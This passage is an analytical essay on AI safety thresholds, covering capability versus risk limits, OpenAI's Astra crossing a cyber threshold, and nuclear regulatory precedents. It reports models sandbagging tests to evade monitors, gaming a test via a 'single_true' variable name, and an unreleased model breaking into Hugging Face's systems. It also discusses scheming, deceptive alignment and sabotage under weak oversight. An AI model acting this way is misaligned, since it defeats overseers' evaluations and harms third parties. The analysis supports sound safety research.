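4. Therefore it lacks A, and could not cause the harm.

Low scores on capability tests are more useful than high ones, because a model that lacks any skill an attack requires can't carry out that attack. A developer therefore doesn't have to test every required skill, as long as the one it tests really is unavoidable. A high score is less informative because the model may still lack other skills that the attack requires.

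A model may not need to be able to design pathogens to reach OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI lists creative ideation and the design of novel pathogens among several important obstacles to reaching that level, and its four tests concern only design. Testing only design seems reasonable for the part of the threshold about new threats. But a model that could carry out the whole engineering cycle by itself might do so with an existing pathogen, and failing a design test would not rule this out.

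The second premise is safest when the test is easier than the real task. OpenAI makes this argument for the human protein test. The model receives laboratory results for about half of the mutations and has to predict only the rest. This is a much more constrained problem than designing something new, so a model that struggles with it probably has limited ability at the harder task. The cut-offs are less well supported. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and for the new tests it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It describes the cut-offs as preliminary.

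A low score can also mislead. In one test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick which one of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0% and its predecessor 7.6%, both well below the 30% cut-off. But if naming the right protein counts as success, picking at random would score about 20%. Results below chance suggest that the models were mishandling the question, perhaps because they weren't told how many candidates would bind. The most notable reason OpenAI gave for dropping the test was different. Some interim versions of the model had worked out that there was only one right answer from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true".

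The argument also assumes that the model performed as well as it could on the tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. The monitors might therefore have missed any sandbagging in the biology tests, although the finding does not show that Astra sandbagged there, since the testers were asking for the behaviour. As models get better at sandbagging undetected, developers will need evidence about how a model behaves before they can conclude what it is unable to do.

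Even a sound inability argument holds only for a limited time. OpenAI no longer uses the tests it used to assess High capability in cyber attacks, because models now do too well on them for the scores to be informative. The company still places Astra below High in AI self-improvement. However, the model found and fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research that had originally taken experienced researchers hours or days, which leaves little room for higher scores on that test.

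### Ability or added harm

Companies disagree about what a threshold should describe. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in July 2026:

| Company and date of policy | What crosses the threshold | Worded as |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Ability |
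| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Ability |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | – |

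OpenAI's thresholds depend only on what a model can do. Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on what people do with the model and how much harm they could have done in a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. This might happen if the model could automate serious attacks but only a few vetted security firms had access to it.

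Google DeepMind's wording is closer to the harm that matters, but nobody can test for "severe scale" directly. Its staff still have to choose tests of ability and decide how much harm a given score implies. OpenAI has to make the same judgment, but only once, when it writes the threshold. This makes OpenAI's threshold easier to check but also easier to get wrong, because if it describes the wrong ability, every assessment that uses it will repeat the error.

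*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, suggests that a model could increase risk before it reaches a capability threshold. The High threshold requires a model to automate cyber work, but a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. The critique also calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high.

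In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic expressed concern about models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyberattacks, but said the exact threshold and necessary safeguards were unclear. It dropped the category in the February 2026 version without resolving either question. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability, but according to Anterola and colleagues, the policy does not commit the company to any safeguards if a result is bad.

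They think OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so the industry could plausibly agree on a common minimum at that level. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at the other two companies.

### Where the threshold should come from

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help decide at what level of ability to set capability thresholds. Companies would then rely primarily on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead with a model.

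A risk model connects the risk limit to a capability threshold. The developer uses it to work out the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back under it. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers those safeguards. Most industries compare risk estimates with limits directly, but the indirect approach has some precedent, since American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate.

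Some invented figures show how this would work. Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Its risk model assumes that 20 people try each year, and that each has a one in a million chance of success without AI. If the model raises each person's chance to p, the added risk is about

20 × (p − 0.000001).

This stays within the limit as long as p is no more than six in a million. The capability threshold should therefore be set where the model would make a typical attacker six times as likely to succeed. If safeguards prevented nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help, the developer could tolerate a model that raised the chance of success to 51 in a million for the rest.

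If 200 people try each year and there are no safeguards, the limit on p falls to 1.5 in a million, and a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success is already too dangerous. Nobody knows whether the right number of attackers is 20 or 200. Even a developer who knew would still have to work out what score on a virology test corresponds to a success rate of six in a million.

A capability threshold moves most of the uncertainty about risk to the moment when somebody sets the threshold, which can be long before a particular model is ready for release. The staff who test each model then only have to compare a score with a cut-off. They would have to redo the risk calculation if the assumptions changed, for instance if the company decided to release a model's weights.

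Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because the calculation is so uncertain. They are equally cautious about using risk estimates directly in release decisions. They would treat an estimate as one consideration among several, and would give estimates a larger role if they become more reliable.

They say capability is easier to evaluate than risk, mainly because risk from AI is so hard to estimate. To evaluate capability, a tester can give a model and a group of experts the same questions, repeat the test with better prompts, and let another laboratory check the result. Risk also depends on conditions outside the test, including how many people want to do harm, how competent they are, and how well everybody else defends themselves, and there are very few past catastrophes to learn from.

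Companies have mostly taken the third part of this advice without the first two. OpenAI sets its cut-off at the 80th percentile of experts but does not derive it from any limit on harm. A novice might become dangerous with help from a model that is only as good as an average expert. Or even help from the best virologist in the world might not be enough if the novice lacks hands-on practice. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether companies' capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues still found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification.

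### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

The link between test and claim matters even more when the concern is the model's own aims. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They argued that to scheme successfully, a model would need both stealth (the ability to reason about oversight and get around it) and situational awareness (the ability to reason about itself, its surroundings and how people are using it).

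They wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found that no leading model at the time showed concerning levels of either. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming in real use.

A big advantage of this approach is that it works whether or not a model has hidden aims, which nobody can reliably detect. But the model's failure on sixteen tests has to support the claim that it could not get around oversight in real use, and that claim has to support the further claim that it could not cause severe harm. A 2026 review led by the safety researcher Stephen Barrett found that the tests only weakly confirmed these stronger claims.

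The argument could fail if a model does badly on a test because it misused an unfamiliar tool, then does better in a setting it knows well. How much stealth a model needs also depends on who is watching. If a company lets a coding model make thousands of changes a day and reviews few of them, the model could sabotage the code without being good at hiding anything. A model's inability to cause harm therefore depends partly on the people overseeing it, and tests of the model don't cover their oversight.

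Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, built a hypothetical case with the DeepMind argument as a component. In it, a company called RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use an AI coding agent to write their software. A scheming agent could make the robots unsafe. The RobotCorp case replaced "severe harm", which the DeepMind argument had left undefined, with a number.

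The number makes the claim much easier to argue about, because "severe harm" could mean anything from an injured worker to the end of civilisation, and a model incapable of the second might be capable of the first. Customers and developers also mean different things by it. RobotCorp has to worry about factory accidents that would matter little in a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. But defining the harm does not improve the sixteen tests. If anything, a lower threshold for harm makes an inability argument harder, because more models can cause harm that meets it.

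Timing also complicates the RobotCorp case. There is a delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, the agent may become more capable during the period the safety claim covers, and faulty code may already be in robots the company has shipped. Pre-deployment test results provide little information about any of these. Barrett and colleagues found that customers like RobotCorp would benefit from being able to build on a safety case for the underlying model, but that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available.

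Their method requires decision-makers to look for simplifications in a safety case that are strictly false and ask whether they are true enough for the decision. The claim "A model that fails these tests cannot scheme successfully" is probably one such simplification. Developers have several ways to find out how true it is.

The most direct check would be to look for counterexamples. Researchers could put many models through a realistic simulation of the deployment, instruct each to sabotage the work without getting caught, and see whether any model that failed the sixteen tests still succeeded. Finding one would seriously damage the argument, while finding none would give it only limited support. If 20 models succeeded at the sabotage and all 20 had passed the tests, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the tests miss fewer than about 14% of capable models, which is too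 weak to justify "almost certainly". Even that conclusion assumes the 20 are a random sample, and in practice many would be closely related.

Developers could also train a model on the kind of task in the tests. If a little training turns failure into success, the original failure reflected the testing more than the model's ability. They could also keep the test material unpublished, as OpenAI did with the data for its three new biology tests, so that a model cannot remember the answers. Testing cannot close the remaining gap, so developers would also need an argument for why the harm requires the ability.

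### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to act on its highest cyber threshold for the first time because of early evidence about Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the day before.

The company's response is hard to separate from its response to an earlier accident. In the preceding weeks, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while agents were running a test of cyber ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI immediately stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then restored these abilities under tighter controls. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain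 larger training runs for longer. It restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August.

The threshold itself triggered narrower measures, which OpenAI adopted before it knew that Astra had crossed it. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, strengthened the encryption and protection of the model's weights, and began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that this kind of monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored.

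By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra meets the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI did not put too much weight on this score, because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

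The better evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra real, well-defended software and no advice. Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack after 29 hours, though the experts later realised this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

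Whether this meets the threshold depends on how one interprets its wording. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's experts describe attacks on two. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI, to its credit, chose the cautious reading, but words like "many" and "hardened" are loose enough that a company wanting to avoid the Critical label could have made a respectable case from the same results.

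OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability. Because the model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI's case for releasing it had to rest on safeguards.

OpenAI's evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added further layers of monitoring and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It judged that all this "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm.

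The threshold did not specify whether 91.5% was enough, whether 80% would have been too low, or how much the other layers had to catch. The forum critique of the framework had made a similar criticism of its misuse safeguards, that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the final decision also rests with OpenAI's leadership, who can approve or reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the board.

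The Hugging Face incident points to a different weakness, which is that a model below a threshold can still cause the kind of trouble the threshold is supposed to anticipate. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so the model that broke into another company's systems was officially below it. The framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for released products would have prevented the incident, but this model had not been released. The trouble was on a much smaller scale than the threshold was meant to anticipate, and it resulted from the model's inclinations as well as its capabilities.

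On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company said it needed a broader approach, which would build on the existing one and bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out those safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. Sandboxing models from the research stage would at least cover a case like the one at Hugging Face without anyone first having to decide whether the model was Critical.

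## The case for numerical risk thresholds in each domain

When OpenAI released Astra, nobody outside the company could tell whether refusing 91.5% of the requests in a jailbreak test was enough. A numerical limit on harm would at least have made the question definite. If OpenAI had promised to keep the yearly chance of a cyber attack that kills 1,000 people below a stated number, its staff would have had to estimate how many attackers would get through, how much Astra would help them, and how often the other safeguards would catch them. The resulting estimate might have been badly wrong, but reviewers would have had specific assumptions to dispute.

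A developer who adopts risk thresholds makes promises of this kind, ideally one for each domain, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues give the fullest argument for risk thresholds, though some of their reasons are much better than others. For now, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

### Aiming at the harm itself

The most basic reason is that risk thresholds concern what people want to prevent, which is deaths and damage. A model's score on a virology test matters only because it may be related to deaths. A company that relies on capability thresholds may pick an ability that turns out to be harmless, or set the threshold too low. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies have mostly considered whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm, and have paid less attention to how likely this is. A model might know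 enough to help a terrorist and still add little risk, because no terrorist can get access to it. An estimate of risk would account for this.

Someone has to decide which harms a risk threshold covers. Koessler and colleagues think the case for thresholds is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company other than the developer, such as one that builds products on the model, could be held to account. One objection to thresholds is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its makers can't foresee all the consequences or fairly be blamed for them. Koessler and colleagues reply that this is a reason to define a threshold's scope carefully.

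They suggest that a threshold might cover only first-order effects, such as an attack by a malicious user, and exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. A yearly limit would suit a company's planning cycle, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Deaths are easier to measure than disinformation or social disruption, so the first thresholds would probably concern deaths.

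Each of these choices makes the limit a slightly less direct measure of harm to society. A limit on deaths from attacks within twelve months is itself a sort of proxy, but it is a much closer one than a test score, so the argument still holds.

### One scale for different dangers

OpenAI can rate a model High in biology and Critical in cyber, but the labels don't show which risk is more likely to kill people. If the company estimated both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it could compare them. Koessler and colleagues argue that developers could then set the same limit for different risks and divide their safety effort among them consistently.

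Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on one of two safeguards. Better monitoring of cyber misuse would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people by one in a million. Better filters on biology questions would cut the yearly chance of an equally deadly disaster by five in a million. The developer should pay for the filters. It can work this out from the two estimates, without a limit on either risk. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company can get the same benefit by estimating its risks and acting on the results, without setting thresholds.

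Thresholds could even worsen how money is divided between the two risks. If the cyber risk in this example were above its limit and the biological risk below, the developer would have to spend the money on monitoring, even though the filters would prevent five times as many expected deaths. British nuclear operators partly avoid this problem because they must keep reducing a risk that is already below the upper boundary, as far as is reasonably practicable.

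Consistency is therefore a reason to estimate risk, but only a weak reason to set a limit on it. A better reason for a limit is that the developer then has to act on the estimate. Without a limit, a developer could calculate a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, publish the figure, and release the model anyway. If it had set a limit of 1 in 10,000 beforehand, it would have to add safeguards or openly break its own rule. But a limit also gives the developer a motive to produce a low estimate, which matters a lot if it does its own estimating.

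Regulators that use the same unit can still set different standards. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. Britain treated a yearly probability of 10⁻⁴ as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 10⁻⁹, which is 100,000 times stricter. The disagreement is easy to see because both limits are numerical.

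### Freedom to choose safeguards

A developer can meet a risk threshold in whatever way it likes. One company might remove dangerous biology from its training data, while another might keep the data and check the identity of everybody who asks about pathogens. A regulator who required one of these methods could lock in a safeguard that looks inferior two years later. Under a risk threshold, a developer that finds a cheaper or better method can switch to it, and Koessler and colleagues expect this to encourage companies to invent new methods.

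This freedom makes more work for whoever checks the result. An inspector can confirm fairly easily that a company monitors every use of a model with tools. But the inspector would have to go through the model's whole risk calculation to confirm that the monitoring keeps the yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators would need a lot of expertise and might have to make their own estimates. They suggest that safety cases could give regulators the details they need.

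The freedom to choose among methods is also worth more in some domains than in others. Red-teamers can count how many of their attacks get past a filter, so a developer can compare filters. But nobody yet knows how much a better understanding of a model's inner workings would reduce the chance that it escapes its developer's control, so a developer facing a numerical limit on loss of control would be choosing among methods whose effects it could not calculate.

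### Dividing one limit among domains

Separate risk limits for each domain would be easier to work with than a single limit on the total risk, although a single limit would be the most direct statement of what society wants. Estimating the risk of a pandemic takes different expertise from estimating the risk of a cyber attack. Koessler and colleagues add that separate limits would let developers use numbers where the data are good and would fit the capability thresholds, which companies already set by domain. Separate limits would also suit governments, where different departments may know about different threats.

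A single total can also hide what a developer knows about individual domains. Suppose a developer knows its cyber risk to within a factor of two, but its estimates of loss-of-control risk run from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵. The total is almost as uncertain as the loss-of-control risk. With separate limits, the developer could at least determine whether its cyber risk is within the limit.

A narrower category needs a stricter limit, because it contains only part of the risk. Take the limit that Buhl and colleagues used for their imaginary model, a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Let C, B and L stand for the model causing such an event during the year through a cyber attack, a biological attack and a loss of control. The developer could allow 4 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the first two and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the third. Then

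P(C or B or L) ≤ P(C) + P(B) + P(L) ≤ 4 × 10⁻⁸ + 4 × 10⁻⁸ + 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷.

(The sketch treats a risk of exactly 10⁻⁷ as unacceptable, so at least one of the three has to come in slightly under its allowance.)

The first step holds no matter how the events are related. If two kinds of event happen in the same year, the sum counts that year twice, so it can overstate the total but never understate it. This is useful because the three risks are clearly not independent. The same jailbreak might help both cyber attackers and biological attackers, and a model that escapes control might do its damage through a cyber attack, which would count under both headings. If the cyber and biological events always happened together, and loss of control never happened without them, the true total would be only 4 × 10⁻⁸.

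The sum covers only the listed routes. A prudent developer would reserve part of the limit for unlisted ones, perhaps by allocating 4 × 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the listed routes and leaving 10⁻⁸ unallocated.

The arithmetic does not require shares of 4, 4 and 2. One reason to give loss of control the smallest share is that it could kill far more people. Suppose a typical qualifying cyber attack would kill 2,000 people and a typical loss of control 10 million. If both risks were at their limits, the expected harm (deaths multiplied by probability) would be 0.00008 deaths a year for cyber attacks and 0.2 for loss of control, or 2,500 times as much. A single cutoff of 1,000 deaths puts both in the same category. Regulators in other industries more often set several limits, with a lower probability for each larger number of deaths, and loss of control would probably need several limits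 too.

Separate limits for each domain can rule out an activity whose total risk would pass a combined limit, as a precedent from rocket launches illustrates. American rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. To simplify licensing, the industry moved to a combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. A launch with risks of 60, 10 and 10 in a million would have failed the old rules, even though its total of 80 is below the 90 they allowed altogether, but it would pass the new one.

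Separate limits for AI seem worth having, at least for now, even though they would sometimes block a model for the same unhelpful reason. Under a combined limit, a developer could offset a well-measured cyber risk with an optimistic guess about the risk of loss of control.

### Ten models at the limit

The same addition works across models, with a less comfortable result. If ten models each carry a yearly risk of 10⁻⁷, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster can be as high as 10⁻⁶. If the risks are independent, the exact figure is

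1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰ ≈ 0.9999996 × 10⁻⁶,

which is the same for any practical purpose. To keep the total at 10⁻⁷, each model would have to stay below 10⁻⁸, and its share for cyber attacks would fall to 4 × 10⁻⁹.

A developer could also easily get around a limit for each model by releasing two specialised versions instead of one, which would give it two risk allowances. The problem is milder for reactors because a company can't build a second one quickly. To limit the total risk, a regulator would have to set a limit for each company or for the whole industry, then divide it among models without knowing in advance how many there will be.

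Adding up the risks is even harder when they are measured as uplift, the increase in risk that a model causes. Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit this increase where the danger already existed without AI. They would state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they leave open whether to measure it against a world that already contains other AI models.

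The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. For example, there might be ten equally capable models, any one of which would raise the yearly chance of a biological disaster by 10⁻⁶. An attacker needs only one, so the other nine add no risk. Each model's uplift is ten times a limit of 10⁻⁷ when compared with a world that has none of them, but zero when the baseline includes the other nine. With the second baseline, all ten companies could release their models and correctly report no uplift, even though the models together raise the risk by 10⁻⁶.

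One solution is to compare each model only with those released before it. The increases then add up to the total risk from all ten, and in this example the first company would account for all of it. That may seem unfair, but it would prevent the outcome Koessler and colleagues fear, in which each company behaves recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so.

### How American nuclear regulators divided their goals

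Buhl and colleagues cite American nuclear policy as the precedent for sub-objectives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history of that policy, shows that the agency took a long time to find numbers it could use.

There was no method for estimating the risk of an American reactor until 1975. In 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals. The committee accepted that engineering judgement would often remain the main or only basis for a decision, but thought that numbers would provide a yardstick. The Commission proposed a policy in 1982, adopted a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial, and issued the final version in August 1986.

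The policy's top-level goals are qualitative. People should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear power. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

Two numerical health objectives define this. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. If the yearly risk from other accidents is 5 in 10,000, the reactor may add at most 5 in 10 million. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The 1983 trial version used 50 miles for this second objective.

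An engineer can't easily design a plant to meet such an objective, because the number of deaths depends on the weather, on where people live, and on how fast they leave. The Commission and its staff therefore looked for limits on events inside the plant:

| What the limit covers | Figure | History |
|---|---|---|
| A core melt, later "core damage" | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | Part of the 1983 trial policy but not of the 1986 one; the Commission approved it as a benchmark in 1990 |
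| A large release of radioactive material | 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | The Commission proposed it in 1986 for further study; the staff stopped trying to define it in 1993 |
| Failure of the containment building after core damage | 0.1 | The Commission accepted it in 1990 for one group of new designs |
| A large release before people nearby have left | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | The staff proposed it in 1997 for judging changes to existing plants |

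The advisory committee arranged the goals in levels. Under its rules, each lower level should be consistent with the one above it and simpler to apply, but not so strict that it amounts to a new policy.

The limit on large releases failed the last of these rules. The staff had tried to define a large release as one that could cause at least one prompt death off the site. They found that, at a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. For example, suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a large release kills one of them. The average person's risk is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ a year, which is 500 times lower than the 5 in 10 million the health objective allows.

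The replacement fits the health objective better. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years and the containment then fails one time in ten, the frequency of releases is 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per year. At that frequency, the plant meets the health objective in this example if an average person within a mile has at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying promptly in a release. The staff chose 10⁻⁵ because they judged from existing risk studies that it was the value needed to meet the objective for prompt deaths without being too strict.

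So the regulator had gone back to proxies. Core damage does not by itself hurt anyone outside the plant, and neither does a high score on a virology test. But the regulator had a risk limit to compare its proxies with, so when one of them turned out to be far too strict, the staff could show this with a calculation. The Commission let them stop work on it and use other limits, although the old figure stayed in the policy statement. Nobody could make such a calculation for OpenAI's cut-off at the 80th percentile of virologists, because OpenAI hasn't said how much risk the cut-off is supposed to allow. Being able to check proxies against a risk limit seems the best argument for numerical risk thresholds in AI, and it holds even if companies keep using capability tests for their daily decisions.

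The precedent gives less support to limits for each domain. The health objectives divide the risk by type of death and the lower limits divide it by stage of an accident, but neither divides it by cause. The closest parallel is a principle the advisers supported in 1985, that no single major issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of any numerical objective. All three shares in the split of 4, 4 and 2 would exceed that limit.

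It also gives little support to a rule that developers must prove a model's risk is below a number before release. A later Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper notes that the 1986 statement "was not a regulation", although it influenced how the agency decided whether to require improvements at existing plants. The Commission used the goals to judge its regulations as a whole. In 1990 it said that the uncertainties were still too great to use numerical objectives as licensing standards.

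### Deriving requirements from hazards

The nuclear regulators started from acceptable risk and worked down from there. Safety engineers also work in the opposite direction, starting with the ways a system could do harm. Feakins and colleagues think that people who write safety cases for AI use the name of this practice but leave out most of what it involves.

Their main complaint is that AI safety cases come too late. In a typical one, the developer argues that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash during testing. On this view, a safety case for an AI model should begin before training, when the developer can still change the data or the design.

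The engineers' procedure begins with a hazard and the hazardous events that could follow from it. The developer first tries to eliminate the hazard or, if that is impossible, to make the events less likely or less severe. Someone with the authority to accept the residual risk then decides whether to do so and records the reasons. In some industries, engineers also assign a "safety integrity level". They assess the risk, set a target, and work out how much a protective system must reduce the risk to reach it. This target determines the requirement for each part of the system.

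Feakins and colleagues apply this thinking to two hazardous events: a model that gives users dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Their top-level goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" in the setting where people use it. This goal has a sub-goal for each risk, that it is "sufficiently controlled". Each sub-goal depends on controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

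For weapons, the developer filters the training data, trains the model to withhold any weapons knowledge it still acquires, verifies users' identities, and monitors the model's outputs. For deceptive alignment, the developer trains the model in ways that make its stated reasoning more faithful, examines its internal workings for signs that it can detect when it is being tested, and uses another model to monitor it for deception.

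The diagram leaves the results blank. In Feakins and colleagues' template, filtering reduces harmful outputs by "X%", and red-teamers need more than "X hours" to find a jailbreak. This is fair enough for an illustration, but no value of X follows from the words "sufficiently controlled". A domain limit would help to fill in the blanks. Suppose the limit for biological attacks is 4 × 10⁻⁸ a year, and the developer estimates the risk without safeguards at 4 × 10⁻⁵. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. If filtering, refusal training and monitoring each let through one attack in ten, and fail independently, together they let through

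0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Each safeguard would therefore have to stop 90% of attacks. If the jailbreaks that defeat the refusal training also defeat the monitoring, those two together still let through one attack in ten. The residual risk is then 4 × 10⁻⁷, ten times the limit, even though each safeguard meets its own requirement. The developer would also need a requirement on how often the safeguards fail together.

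Deceptive alignment is much harder to treat this way. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which a training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But these are rates of behaviour in tests, and nobody knows the baseline probability of catastrophe to which the tenfold reduction should be applied.

Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to be difficult to apply to frontier AI. They describe setting derived requirements as one of the most significant challenges for AI safety cases, because AI developers mostly lack the established standards that other industries can start from.

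They also raise the problem that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, both the severity and the risk seem infinite. They suggest that the ALARP rule eases this problem, because it lets a developer stop adding safety measures once the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm really is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to it, and the developer can never stop. A limit on the probability of such an event does give a stopping point, though somebody has to defend the number chosen.

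### Where reactors and AI models differ

The American nuclear precedent for numerical goals is weakest for deliberate attacks, which account for most of the risk from AI in two of the three domains, cyber and biology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of its 1983 goals because it saw "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". It intended to keep those risks very low by other means. The later staff paper confirms that the goals don't cover safeguards, the agency's term for protecting nuclear material.

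The goals also don't cover economic harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Commission's staff offered to explore a new policy on property damage outside a plant, but in 2013 the Commission chose only to update its cost-benefit guidance. An AI developer who copied this approach would have a limit on deaths but not on economic damage, such as that from an attack on the banking system.

Reactor risk is also easier to limit because most accidents that could release a lot of radioactive material involve damage to the core. A limit on core damage therefore covers earthquakes, pump failures and operator mistakes together. AI has no equivalent single event. To cause harm, a novice might need help with laboratory work, an expert might need only a design, and a model acting on its own might need neither. A capability threshold that covers one of these cases could easily miss the others.

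A reactor also stays in one place and runs for decades, so engineers have time to study it and learn how often its parts fail. A developer may change an AI model after release, and users find new ways to get more out of it. Even for reactors, risk estimates can change a lot. An older report on the website of the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, compares Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The first calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was only twice as likely.

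If estimates for two nearly identical reactors can shift by a factor of six relative to each other, a developer shouldn't attach much meaning to the difference between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 4 × 10⁻⁸ for an AI model. Nuclear engineers can at least estimate the rate of rare large failures from a long record of small ones. AI developers come closest to having such a record for cyber attacks, because people attempt them every day.

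## Whether capability tests can be turned into measured risk: cyber attacks

Cyber attacks are probably the easiest of the severe AI risks to measure. Surveys record some of the losses, and testers can watch a model break into a practice network. If developers can turn test scores into estimates of harm in any domain, they should be able to do so for cyber attacks.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Testing a model's hacking ability identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, but it doesn't show how many people will use the model to attack someone or how much damage each attack will do.

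In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues calculated that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime if anyone could use it through a public interface. They call their parameter values illustrative and make strong claims only about public access. But they published the whole calculation, so readers can see which inputs produce the estimate.

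### Attempts, success and cost

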